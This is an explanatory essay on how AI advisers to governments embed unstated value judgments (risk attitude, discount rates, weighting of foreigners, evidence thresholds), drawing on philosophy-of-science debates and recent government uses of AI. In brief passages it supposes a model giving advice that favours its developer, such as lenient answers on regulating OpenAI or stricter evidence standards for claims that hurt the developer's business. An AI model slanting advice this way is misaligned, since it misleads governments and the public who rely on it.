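# Hidden value judgments in AI strategic recommendations to governments

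## What a strategic recommendation is made of

A strategic recommendation is advice to a government about which course to take on a matter with large and lasting effects, such as how to deter a rival state or how much to spend on preparing for a pandemic. Governments have long taken such advice from generals, economists and civil servants, and some have begun to take it from AI systems. Any such advice combines claims about the world with value judgments about how much risk to accept, how much the future counts, whose welfare counts and which goals matter. These judgments can reverse the recommendation, yet its wording often doesn't reveal them.

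### The reserve case

In an invented example, a government asks an AI adviser whether to build an emergency reserve, which would cost 10 billion now. There is a 10 percent chance that a crisis in 20 years will cause a loss of 200 billion, with 120 billion at home and 80 billion in neighboring states. The reserve would prevent all of that loss. The adviser recommends building it.

Behind those two words lie four kinds of material.

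| Part | In the reserve case | What could settle a dispute about it |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Build the reserve, or do not | Engineering, law and budgets |
| Predicted outcomes | 10 billion gone now; in a crisis, a loss of 200 billion without the reserve and none with it | Costings, the record of past crises |
| Probabilities | A 10 percent chance of the crisis | How often such crises have happened, forecasters' track records |
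| Values | Whether a one-in-ten chance of sparing people 200 billion in 20 years, two-fifths of it abroad, is worth 10 billion today | Evidence helps, but cannot settle it alone |

Evidence could not settle the last row even if the adviser had perfect foresight. Suppose it knows for certain that the crisis will come, and that spending 10 billion today will spare people a loss of 200 billion in 20 years. "Build it" still does not follow without the premise that sparing them that loss is worth spending the 10 billion. Nearly everybody would accept this premise, but it is a value judgment rather than a fact.

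When the outcome is uncertain again, there is less agreement. One minister looks at the table and wants the reserve. Another accepts every figure but refuses, because there is a nine in ten chance that the money will buy nothing. They disagree even though neither has missed a fact that the other could point out.

The usual way to get from such a table to an answer is a cost-benefit sum, and the adviser in the example has done one:

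- Average loss prevented: 0.10 × (120 + 80) = 20 billion
- The same amount valued today: 20 / 1.035^20 = 10.05 billion
- Cost today: 10 billion

The reserve comes out ahead by 50 million on an outlay of 10 billion. The example uses a narrow margin to show what changes the answer. The calculation follows rules that the government's question didn't specify. It treats a possible loss as exactly as bad as a certain loss equal to its size times its probability, which economists call being risk-neutral. It reduces the weight of later losses by 3.5 percent for each year of delay (the discount rate). It counts a billion lost abroad the same as a billion lost at home. And it takes minimizing financial losses as the goal.

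Each of these rules expresses a value judgment, which is a claim or choice about what is good, fair or worth its downsides that evidence alone cannot settle. A value parameter is a number or rule that expresses such a judgment in an analysis. The 3.5 percent is one, and so is the weight of 1 on losses abroad, which is easy to overlook because multiplying by 1 doesn't change the figures.

Real advice is messier than the table. The adviser compared building with not building, so a person or a system had already decided to leave out a reserve of half the size, or one that the neighbors help pay for. The outcomes are in money, so any deaths in the crisis have been either converted into money or left out. Even the probabilities may involve value judgments, because an adviser has to decide how much evidence is enough before giving a figure, and some philosophers argue that this decision should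 take into account the consequences of being wrong, which they call inductive risk.

### What makes a value judgment hidden

A value judgment is hidden when a recommendation depends on it but a reader cannot find it in the text. Hidden value judgments differ from other faults in advice, and the differences matter because each fault needs its own remedy.

Suppose the reserve would actually cost 12 billion. The recommendation to build it then rests on a factual error, which someone who knows the price of warehouses can catch. Or suppose the adviser habitually overstates the chance of disasters, and gives 10 percent where 8 would be right. At 8 percent, the protection is worth only about 8 billion today, and the recommendation changes to "don't build it." A biased forecast like this is harder to catch than a wrong price, because one crisis or one quiet period proves little, but comparing many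 of the adviser's forecasts with what happened would reveal the bias.

Suppose every figure is correct. The adviser has still given the neighbors full weight and judged the options by their average outcome, without telling the minister that it did either. Checking the facts won't reveal these choices, because they are value judgments. So the minister doesn't know that someone with the same facts and different values could reasonably have advised the opposite.

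With the same judgments stated openly, the recommendation would read something like, "Building it is slightly better than not building it, if you count losses abroad the same as losses at home, go by the average outcome, and discount future costs and benefits at 3.5 percent a year." The minister may disagree with all of these judgments, but she would know what she was rejecting.

The definition does not require an intention to deceive. A human economist who uses the house discount rate out of habit hides a value judgment from the cabinet as effectively as one who does so deliberately. Whether a judgment is hidden also depends on the reader. A finance official who knows the house rate will notice its effect on a calculation when a foreign minister would not. The categories can also overlap. If an adviser raises a probability estimate because it treats a missed disaster as worse than a false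 alarm, the reader gets a value judgment in the form of a biased forecast.

The phrase "the safest option is X" ranks the two options only once somebody has chosen which danger matters. The reserve is the safest option for protecting the country from the crisis, but going without it is the safest option for protecting the treasury from spending 10 billion on a store that will most likely never be needed. If the danger is specified, as in "X gives the lowest chance of a loss above 100 billion", the sentence becomes an ordinary factual claim, which is true of the reserve on the figures given.

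"The optimal policy is Y" sounds more technical, and is probably more misleading for that reason. In mathematics, an option is optimal only relative to an objective, the quantity to be maximized or minimized. The statement "Building minimizes the average loss, discounted at 3.5 percent, with all affected states counted equally" is correct, and a person who would never build the reserve can agree with it. Without the objective, the statement sounds like the result of a calculation but works as an instruction.

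This suggests a rough test, which is to write the missing standard back into the sentence and ask whether someone with different values could now accept it as true and still decline to act on it. If so, the original sentence contained a value judgment. Leaving the standard out can be harmless when everyone shares it, as when a harbor pilot names the safest berth and everyone aboard has the same danger in mind. The omission matters when another defensible standard would have led to a different choice, which happens often in strategic questions.

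### Where a language model's leanings come from

The AI advisers now available to governments are mostly language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in existing documents, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. In the next stage, called post-training, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, often against rules the developer has written, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to favor answers that rate well. No one has to enter a discount rate or a weight for foreigners' interests. But the documents come disproportionately from some countries and professions, and raters may prefer answers that sound decisive, or answers that sound careful.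 Patterns that earned good ratings on everyday questions about recipes and spreadsheets also carry over to questions about reserves and wars, on which perhaps no one ever rated an answer. A model can therefore consistently favor caution, or one country's interests, without anyone having chosen this, and its developer may find out only by testing for it.

### What governments use AI for now

Most documented use so far has been for research, summaries and drafting rather than strategic advice. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes how British officials in 2025 used an in-house tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes. According to the government, this took about two hours and cost about £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The Italian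 Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and New Zealand's law-drafting office tried it in 2025 for first drafts of explanatory notes. Even sorting is not quite neutral, since a complaint that fits no theme may never reach a minister. Stokel-Walker points out that once officials rely on such a filter for consequential decisions, it becomes part of the decision-making system.

Some British uses of AI come closer to the decision itself. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports that the government used AI to analyze departments' funding bids in the June 2025 Spending Review, and that officials use it to summarize ministers' briefings. He concludes that foreign software now helps to decide how much Britain spends on schools and hospitals. This goes further than the facts he reports, because analyzing a bid does not decide whether it is granted. But a summary that left out a bid's best argument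 would have nearly the same effect as refusing it.

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had not used chatbots for ministerial business, according to a freedom-of-information response that Tech.eu reported in 2026. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice. The government said in the same report that ministers make the final decisions, but they can do so and still rely on a briefing paper whose value judgments they never saw.

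The most public episode took place in South Korea in October 2026, when President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of the newly launched Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service to attend Cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) describes how Lee posted answers from Google's Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to these answers, the objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority. Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. One reported an answer that attendance could make the investigators look less independent, and another was told that regular attendance was inappropriate.

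Lee's office replied that he "only checked facts on laws with the AI". The Act does put the agencies under the president. But whether their chiefs should sit in Cabinet depends on how much weight to give presidential supervision relative to the appearance of independence. The Act doesn't settle that, so both sides' answers are compatible with it. Na Kyung-won, a lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". That is a fair description of one way a value judgment can enter a recommendation. The person asking supplies the judgment, and the AI's answer makes it look like a finding.

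Framing may not explain all of the disagreement, though. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites two researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who observe that chatbots can respond differently even to identical questions. Lee's critics had something to test because he showed how he uses AI. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he uses AI too, but declined to say how.

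In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson answers a journalist's questions prompted by the Korean episode. She says leaders should always state where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it, and warns that a source a chatbot cites may not be the material that produced its answer. Her advice works well for the statute, which anyone can look up, but helps less with the weighing, which may have no source at all.

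The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest toward using AI for strategic advice. In June 2025 its prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet and all federal boards from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved another system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, link it to national priorities and present recommendations.

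To combine four kinds of impact into one recommendation, the system needs some way to weigh them against each other, such as a rate at which a gain in revenue offsets damage to a coastline. The official description refers to national priorities but gives no rates. Past Cabinet decisions may supply them, since The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the system will connect new topics to relevant past decisions. If so, it could carry forward priorities that ministers never meant as a precedent.

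*Emirati experts* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, quotes specialists who expect the system to support ministers without replacing their judgment. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, also calls for governance frameworks that cover transparency, validation and accountability. All this is evidence of what the government intends, but it doesn't show how often ministers will depart from a recommendation or whether they will be able to tell what assumptions it rests on.

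In defense, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System lets users identify targets and weigh response options in a single interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, a proposal from the Washington think tank CSIS, would have models generate menus of policy options for the president's security staff. It promises "data-driven policy recommendations, not assumptions". Yet its example is a search for options that let Ukraine negotiate from a position of strength. That goal is contestable, and someone has to supply it because it doesn't come from the data.

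### Advisers that leaders would find hard to ignore

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed scenarios of superhuman AI, thinks ministers will not always be able to dismiss a chatbot's advice as easily as they can today. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he expects AI to reach far beyond engineering and medicine into fields that people now treat as matters of subjective judgment, including foreign affairs and political forecasting. He argues that many disputes in these fields are about questions that have factual answers, but ones that are hard or expensive to get.

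His main example is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, AI advisers would have shown governments that prevention was worth far more than they spent on it. During the outbreak, a local official in Wuhan who feared blame for raising the alarm could have followed an honest AI's advice and pointed to it afterwards. In the United States, trusted AI advisers would have urged leaders to overrule the Centers for Disease Control, which blocked other laboratories' tests while its own test failed. They would also have urged them to spend at least ten times as much on getting vaccines early.

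AI advice could affect how voters assign blame, as well as give leaders better information. Shulman says that politicians could cite the AI's advice to defend an unpopular decision, and that a leader who went against advice everyone knew to be the best estimate would look much worse to voters if things then went wrong.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raises several objections. Even a very clever adviser may be unable to answer some social questions without experiments that no one can run. People may distrust a system with an excellent record, as they distrust good experts now. Politics is also about power. The president's opponents had less to gain from a vaccine before the election, and might have asked their own advisers how to slow it down. Shulman answers the first objection by saying that some people already forecast such matters better than others, so forecasting skill exists and can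 be improved. The objection about power is harder to answer with better forecasts, because it concerns the adviser's purpose. In Shulman's account, the adviser serves the objectives of the whole country when a local official asks, but serves the president's chances of reelection when the president asks.

His case for prevention is itself a recommendation that can be broken into parts. He says that, by "actuarial value", it was worth spending $100 billion in one year to block a pandemic in the next. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion, so the spending would break even at a 1 percent chance of a pandemic. Like the reserve calculation, this multiplies a loss by its probability and compares the result with a cost, using the average outcome as the standard. If the real chance is well above 1 percent, most people's values would endorse the spending, and leaving the standard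 unstated does no harm, unlike in the reserve case, which has no such margin.

Shulman does worry about trust, and imagines someone asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and getting an answer that favors the company. He hopes that AI systems will be easier to inspect than people, so that rivals could verify how an adviser works. Such inspection might also reveal value judgments, which a good track record would not do. Years of accurate forecasts would give a cabinet sound reason to accept the adviser's 10 percent, but no reason to accept that 80 billion lost abroad should count in full. Yet in the world Shulman describes, a minister who turned the reserve down because they disagreed with counting those losses in full would look to voters like someone who had ignored the best estimate.

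## Whether advice can be free of value judgments

One remedy for hidden value judgments would be to keep values out of the advice, so that the adviser supplies the facts and the minister decides what matters. The idea is much older than AI, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether even a perfect scientist could follow it.

The argument starts from a gap between facts and values that the Scottish philosopher David Hume described in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morality would move without warning from explaining how things are to explaining how they ought to be. He could not see how an "ought" could follow from statements that contain only an "is". So even perfect foresight could not settle whether to build the reserve. Facts are still relevant to values. Most people would care more about the reserve if they learned that the crisis would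 kill children, but only because they already care about children.

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber used this gap to divide the work between experts and politicians. In his view, an expert can tell a politician which means would achieve a given end, what side effects they would have, and whether two of the politician's aims conflict. Choosing the end is left to the politician, because no science can settle that choice and the politician must answer for it. An AI adviser that kept to Weber's division would tell the cabinet what the reserve costs and what it would prevent, but would not recommend building it. The South Korean president's office relied on much the same division when it told critics that the president had only checked facts with Gemini.

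### What the ideal rules out

The modern version of Weber's position, which philosophers call the value-free ideal, holds that moral and political values should play no part in assessing or reporting evidence. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, divides this ideal into two claims, that scientists should avoid such values as far as possible and that they can avoid them, at least in principle.

He also lists limits that make the ideal narrower than its name suggests. It permits standards that help scientists find the truth, such as a preference for theories that explain more. It applies to how scientists weigh evidence, but not to what they choose to study or what is done with the results. It does not apply to value judgments too small to change a finding. Scientists who fall short of the ideal do not refute it, just as liars do not refute the ideal of honesty. A government can therefore make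 a value judgment by asking its AI adviser about pandemics rather than floods without breaching the ideal. The adviser would breach it by playing down good evidence of a pandemic to avoid alarming people.

Dressel describes two reasons for wanting such a rule. If scientists let their values shape their findings, they restrict the choices of people who rely on those findings, without those people's consent. Values may also lead scientists to believe what they would like to be true. The concern about restricting choices may be even greater for an AI adviser than for a scientist, since many ministries can consult the same model.

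Some scientists who advise governments support the ideal of value-free advice. In *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed scientists who write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They saw value-freedom as a goal, although it conflicted with their sense of moral responsibility and their wish to be useful to policymakers.

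### Rudner's argument from inductive risk

The classic argument against the ideal comes from the American philosopher Richard Rudner. Others had already pointed out that scientists choose their topics according to their values and have human failings. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found these points weak, because they show only that values surround science. He wanted to show that a flawless scientist would need them to do the work itself. His argument has four premises:

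1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, it would be to be wrong.

Making value judgments is therefore part of a scientist's job. Rudner points out that we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, but would accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects on much weaker evidence. He also wonders how sure the scientists who built the first atomic bomb needed to be that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever framed the question that way.

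We can calculate how strong "strong enough" is. Suppose a claim has probability *p*, wrongly accepting it does harm *A*, and wrongly rejecting it does harm *B*. Accepting the claim does less harm on average when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). If wrongly approving a drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly discarding it, the inspector needs to be more than 99.9 percent sure that it is safe. For the buckles, if both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

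In the reserve case, the claim is that the crisis will come, and accepting it means building the reserve. If the government builds and no crisis comes, it wastes 10 billion. If it doesn't build and the crisis comes, it loses 100.5 billion in today's money but saves the 10 billion, so the mistake costs 90.5 billion. The threshold is therefore 10 / (10 + 90.5), or 9.95 percent. Judged by average costs, a claim can be worth acting on even if it is nine times as likely to be false as true.

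An AI adviser that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a crisis is coming also applies a threshold of evidence. Its developer may never have set that threshold. If raters penalized false alarms more heavily than missed dangers, the model would have learned to warn only when the evidence is strong.

### Reporting probabilities and accepting nothing

Three years later, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted Rudner's reasoning but rejected his first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to give the vaccine to pet monkeys but too low to give it to children. A scientist who accepts or rejects "this batch is safe" will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.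 Jeffrey concludes that scientists should give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide how to act, rather than accept any hypothesis themselves.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 percent. Jeffrey answered that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either. Heather Douglas, the philosopher who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, objected that this leads to an endless series, in which each probability needs another probability to measure its reliability.

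The philosopher Tobias Henschen thinks the series of estimates is short in practice. In an animal experiment, researchers can estimate the probability of the hypothesis, then the probability that their statistical assumptions hold, then the probability that the measurements behind those assumptions are sound. After that they have nothing left to estimate.

Henschen is probably right about the series, but Rudner's reply doesn't require it to be endless. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, point out that anyone who states a probability has already decided how many possible sources of error to consider and how precise a figure to give. A more cautious answer is vaguer, and neither mathematics nor evidence determines the right balance between caution and precision. Jeffrey called Rudner's reply one of the weightiest difficulties for his view. He noted that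 even Rudolf Carnap's logical theory of probability, then still in development, required someone to choose the function that turns evidence into probabilities, and Carnap described that choice as a practical decision. The dispute is still open, and Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defense of Jeffrey that draws on theories of rational belief.

AI suits Jeffrey's proposal better than the science of the 1950s did. He admitted that it bore little resemblance to real science, whose textbooks print the laws of electromagnetism without probabilities. A language model can attach a probability to every claim in a briefing if instructed to. It could also follow an alternative that Jeffrey allowed, a separate judgment for each use of the vaccine. That would take a human expert a lot of time, but a model could return "not safe enough" to the doctor and "safe enough"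 to the vet within seconds. These judgments would depend on what each of them had at stake. If they supplied that information, the judgments would reflect their own values, but a model that guessed it would be making the value judgment that Jeffrey wanted to leave to the user.

### Deciding what to believe and deciding what to do

Isaac Levi, another American philosopher, defended the ideal differently in 1960. He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. A scientist who only wants the truth can treat every error as equally serious, whatever harm it would do outside the laboratory. The scientist still has to choose how cautious to be, but Levi did not consider this a moral choice. When the evidence is too weak, the scientist can suspend judgment. Levi and Jeffrey can't both be right, since Levi's scientist accepts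 hypotheses and Jeffrey's never does. Henschen does not choose between them, but argues that the critics have refuted neither and that philosophers therefore trust the argument from inductive risk more than they should.

Henschen's best example is the Higgs boson. Physicists announced the discovery of this particle in 2012, only after their signal was so strong that background noise alone would have produced one like it less than once in three million tries. No law or medical treatment depended on the answer. The physicists were strict because they had searched in many places, which made flukes likely, and because a false discovery would have misdirected later research. Henschen grants that these reasons are practical, but they are not moral or political. This looks like a fair description of particle physics, and it shows that a standard of proof need not come from a judgment about public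 welfare.

Advice to governments is a harder case, because ministers ask questions in order to act on the answers. Henschen would have the scientist say either "we have found an effect" or "we suspend judgment", and leave the authorities to decide what to do in the meantime. This division is less clear in practice, because an official who reads that nobody has shown a chemical to be harmful may well conclude that it is safe. An AI adviser's statement that "there is no strong evidence that a crisis is coming" is ambiguous in the same way. It might be a report on the evidence or a suggestion that the government need not prepare, and a minister who sees only the sentence can't tell which.

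Some defenders of the value-free ideal accept that advice is a special case. In *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025) argue that scientists have good internal reasons for their standards of evidence, and that the mere possibility of error does not oblige them to bring in social values. They think doing so would make matters worse, because disagreements about social values are harder to resolve than disagreements about evidence. But they allow that a more limited form of the inductive risk argument may apply to scientific policy advice, and possibly to research that has to be done fast. AI advice to a cabinet could easily involve both policy advice and research done under time pressure.

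### Choices made earlier in the research

Douglas extended Rudner's argument from a study's final conclusion to the steps that lead up to it. Her main example is research in which scientists fed rats dioxins, which are toxic industrial by-products, to find out whether the chemicals cause liver cancer. Too many false positives lead governments to regulate industry more than they need to, and too many false negatives leave the public exposed. Douglas finds this trade-off at several stages of the research.

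Researchers choose how large a difference between rats exposed to dioxins and unexposed rats they will count as real. In Henschen's hypothetical example, 25 of 100 exposed rats develop tumors, against 15 of 100 unexposed rats. If dioxins had no effect, a gap that large would appear about 4 percent of the time. The result therefore counts as evidence of harm if researchers tolerate a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, but not if they tolerate only 1 percent. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook of his day that called such levels customary and said there was "nothing sacred" about them.

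To count the tumors, pathologists have to examine slides of the rats' livers, and some slides are borderline. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide cancer will make dioxins look more dangerous than one who calls none of them cancer. Researchers must then extrapolate from the high doses in the experiment to the low doses that people receive. On one model, doses below some threshold do no harm, while on another, any dose does some harm. Uygun-Tunc and Tunc note that the experiments used too few animals to show which model was right, and that using more would have cost a good deal more.

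Henschen replies that all these risks add up to the total risk of error in the final result, so a scientist can deal with them there. If the slides are doubtful, researchers can do the calculation twice, once with every borderline slide counted as cancer and once with none. This works well for one doubtful step. With ten steps and two reasonable choices at each, there are 1,024 possible results, and someone has to select which ones to report. Hicks and colleagues similarly argue that running several models instead of one is good practice, but that an analyst must still decide which models to include and how many are enough.

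An AI adviser working on the reserve would also face borderline cases. Suppose it finds 100 past situations that resemble the present one. Five led to a clear crisis, and ten more led to events that some historians call crises and others call bad years. The estimated chance of a crisis is 5 percent if the adviser counts none of those ten events and 15 percent if it counts them all. A government statistician would probably leave a note about how she had classified them. A language model may classify all ten while writing a single sentence, and the minister will see only the percentage.

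Douglas concludes in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* that scientists should replace the value-free ideal with another that still protects their integrity. In her account, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but may never count as a reason to think a claim is true. Henschen objects that without the value-free ideal, scientists could not criticize research for serving its sponsor. He cites a finding that 5 percent of published reports on new drugs were unfavorable when the drug's developer paid for them, compared with 38 percent when an independent body paid.

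Douglas's rule would forbid a company to treat its hope of profit as evidence that the drug works. The rule is harder to apply to a company that only demands unusually strong proof of side effects, because that is a choice about how much evidence is enough. Douglas would have to say that the company is weighing the errors wrongly, which is a moral criticism rather than a scientific one. Critics of an AI developer would face the same difficulty if its model applied a higher standard of evidence to claims that could hurt the developer's business.

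### Putting a belief into the minister's words

An adviser whose beliefs are free of values may still make value judgments when putting those beliefs into words. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed and sets out to repair it. An adviser's beliefs may be finely graded, but policymakers work with coarse terms, such as "low risk", "likely" or a round number. When a belief falls between two of these terms, the adviser has to choose one, and each choice makes one mistake more likely and another less likely. Steele concludes that science advisers cannot avoid value judgments because of the practical conditions under which they work.

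The table shows how much this can matter in the reserve case by repeating the original recommendation's calculation with several values from the adviser's range of 5 to 15 percent.

| Chance of the crisis | Average loss prevented, in today's money | Compared with the cost of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5.0 billion | 5.0 billion short |
| 9.6 percent | 9.65 billion | 0.35 billion short |
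| 10 percent | 10.05 billion | 0.05 billion ahead |
| 15 percent | 15.1 billion | 5.1 billion ahead |

An adviser who wrote "about 10 percent" would be honestly reporting the middle of the range, and the reserve would narrowly pass. If the adviser's best estimate were 9.6 percent, the reserve would fail, but rounding to the nearest whole number would make it pass. "The risk is low" would be equally honest and would probably end the discussion, while "the risk could be as high as 15 percent" would probably get the reserve built. Each phrase is defensible, but a minister who received only one would have little idea that the evidence also supported the others.

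Agreeing on what the words mean prevents misunderstanding, but each term still covers a wide range of probabilities. The IPCC defines "unlikely" as a chance of no more than 33 percent and "very unlikely" as no more than 10 percent. It also states how confident it is. Dethier (2023) discusses an example in which the IPCC expresses high confidence that a key measure of warming is "likely" to fall within a certain range. On this scale, the crisis is "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely", because part of the adviser's range lies above 10 percent. But a 30 percent chance is also "unlikely", and at 30 percent the reserve would be worth three times its cost.

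### Hedging and fixed standards

The philosopher Gregor Betz, who wrote one of the main recent defenses of the value-free ideal, agrees that a scientist who must answer "yes" or "no" on thin evidence will need values, but he denies that policy advisers have to answer that way. They can give a range, show how the result changes with an assumption, or say only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. If the hedged claim is still doubtful, they can weaken it until it is beyond reasonable doubt. Betz's benchmark is the kind of fact that governments take for granted, such as that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. Anyone could in theory be wrong about these facts, but no sensible decision depends on that possibility. He points to the IPCC's guidance for its authors, which asks for a full probability distribution only where the evidence supports one, and for weaker statements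 otherwise.

Douglas argued that deciding whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough is a moral judgment. Betz answers that this is false of sufficiently weak statements, and he seems right. But weak statements may not help anyone decide. It might be beyond reasonable doubt that the chance of the crisis lies between 1 and 40 percent. The benefit of the reserve then lies between 1 and 40 billion, a range that is almost no help to a minister deciding whether to spend 10 billion. Hicks and colleagues regard this tension between being reliable and being informative as the core of the argument from inductive risk. Betz would reply that an adviser who knows no more than this should say so, and that ministers should decide how to act on it. That is fair when the adviser really knows no more. But if the adviser thinks that 5 to 15 percent is very probably right, though not beyond reasonable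 doubt, it must either withhold a useful estimate or risk misleading the minister.

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks that Betz's use of the IPCC fails, because the IPCC still has to translate its findings into terms others can use. Yet he defends something close to the value-free ideal for scientists who speak to the public. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, using research on neonicotinoid insecticides as his case, he treats the argument from inductive risk as a claim about what scientists owe their audience. An expert advising one official can adapt the standard of proof to what that official has at stake, but an expert addressing everyone at once can't, because the listeners have different things at stake. John proposes that public statements meet a fixed, high standard that doesn't shift with the consequences of each claim. The reasons for this rule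 are partly moral, but scientists who follow it do not consult their own values each time they speak. Courts similarly require the same proof of guilt for every defendant.

A fixed high standard also means that scientists will stay silent about some real dangers. A crisis with a 15 percent chance is far from established, but by the adviser's calculation the reserve would be worth 1.5 times its cost at that probability. Officials who waited for an established danger would never build it. John accepts that policymakers must sometimes act on claims that science has not established.

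Language models don't fully match either of John's settings. An adviser that answers one minister's question in private may run on the same model that answers millions of other people. If the developer has trained that model to apply one standard of proof for everybody, the standard may be wrong for the minister. In *Epistemic risk paternalism*, John (2019) uses the term "epistemic risk misalignment" for cases in which scientists decide how to handle the risk of error using values that their audience does not share. He is writing about human scientists, but the term would also apply to a model that was trained to be cautious with the public's medical questions and then advised a defense ministry.

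### Whether a full probability distribution is enough

Suppose that an AI adviser doesn't round its estimate to "10 percent" or "low risk", but gives the minister a curve showing how much weight it puts on each value between 5 and 15 percent. This seems to escape Rudner's argument, and Dressel helps to explain why. He considers an ideal reasoner who updates probabilities perfectly, and reconstructs the argument so that it applies only when three conditions hold: the evidence leaves a choice open, the reasoner cannot avoid making the choice, and the choice affects things that matter outside science. The reserve example meets the first and third conditions, but not the second, because an adviser that gives the whole curve doesn't have to choose between "a crisis is coming" and "no crisis is coming". The adviser therefore escapes the argument in the form that Rudner gave it.

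But the adviser still has to choose the shape of the curve. If it gives every percentage point in the range the same weight, the average is 10 percent and the reserve passes by 50 million. It could instead give equal weight to equal ratios, so that the range from 5 to 7.5 percent counts as much as that from 10 to 15. The average is then 9.1 percent, the benefit is 9.15 billion, and the reserve fails by about 850 million. Statisticians use both methods to represent ignorance within a range, and nothing in the adviser's evidence favors either.

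Choosing between the curves need not be a value judgment, since the adviser could do it on mathematical grounds or even by tossing a coin. But the choice determines the recommendation, so an adviser that knows this and doesn't say so is withholding something important from the minister. Reporting both curves would be better. That would satisfy Betz and take a machine almost no extra work. But it would leave the minister with two answers, and a real briefing rests on dozens of such estimates. Nobody in a cabinet will read two curves for each. A person or perhaps another AI system will summarize them, and will face Steele's problem of fitting them into coarse terms.

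Dressel concludes that inductive risk does not force the ideal reasoner to use moral or political values in a way that defeats the ideal, but that the reasoner should use them in some cases. Today's language models are not ideal reasoners, and a habit of sounding careful or decisive can affect the probabilities they give. People can detect such a bias from past forecasts, but they can't tell from those forecasts how many doubtful events the model should have counted as crises.

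### Why a recommendation still needs values

All of these defenses apply to forecasts but not to recommendations to act. Jeffrey gives the example of a frozen lake. Someone is four times as confident that the ice will hold as that it will break. If skating would be as good as a soaking would be bad, it makes sense to skate. If a soaking would be five times as bad as skating would be good, it makes sense to stay on the bank. The confidence is the same in both cases, so the right choice also depends on how much each outcome matters to the skater.

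A minister deciding on the reserve can likewise accept the adviser's figure of 10 percent and still refuse to build it, even if Jeffrey is right and the figure contains no value judgment. Levi's scientist decides only what to believe, and so cannot tell the minister what to do. Betz would let the adviser recommend an option only conditionally, in the form "if you hold these values, choose this option", because the adviser then isn't asserting the values.

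A developer therefore can't use the value-free ideal to defend an AI system that tells a government to build. Rudner thought that scientists who ignored their value judgments would still make them, but haphazardly, and he wanted them to state precisely what those judgments were. His opponents deny that a forecast must contain value judgments, but they have no reason to deny that a recommendation to build does.

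## How much risk to accept

The two ministers who accepted the same figures for the reserve but disagreed about building it have different risk attitudes. A risk attitude is how much of the average outcome someone will give up to avoid a gamble (risk aversion) or to take one (risk seeking). A risk-neutral adviser, like the one that made the original calculation, looks only at the average.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives an example. Nate and Kate both think that dinner at a new restaurant would be more than twice as good as dinner at an old one, and both put their chance of getting a table there at 50 percent. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate goes to the old one, where she is sure of a table. If Kate had thought the chance was only 20 percent, watching the door for a few evenings would have corrected her, but no amount of watching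 could show that she is wrong to prefer a sure dinner.

In the reserve case, the minister who refuses to build is the one taking the gamble. Building has a fixed cost, while refusing leaves the country exposed to a far larger loss. Refusing sounds careful because it keeps 10 billion in the treasury.

### Four ways to value a gamble

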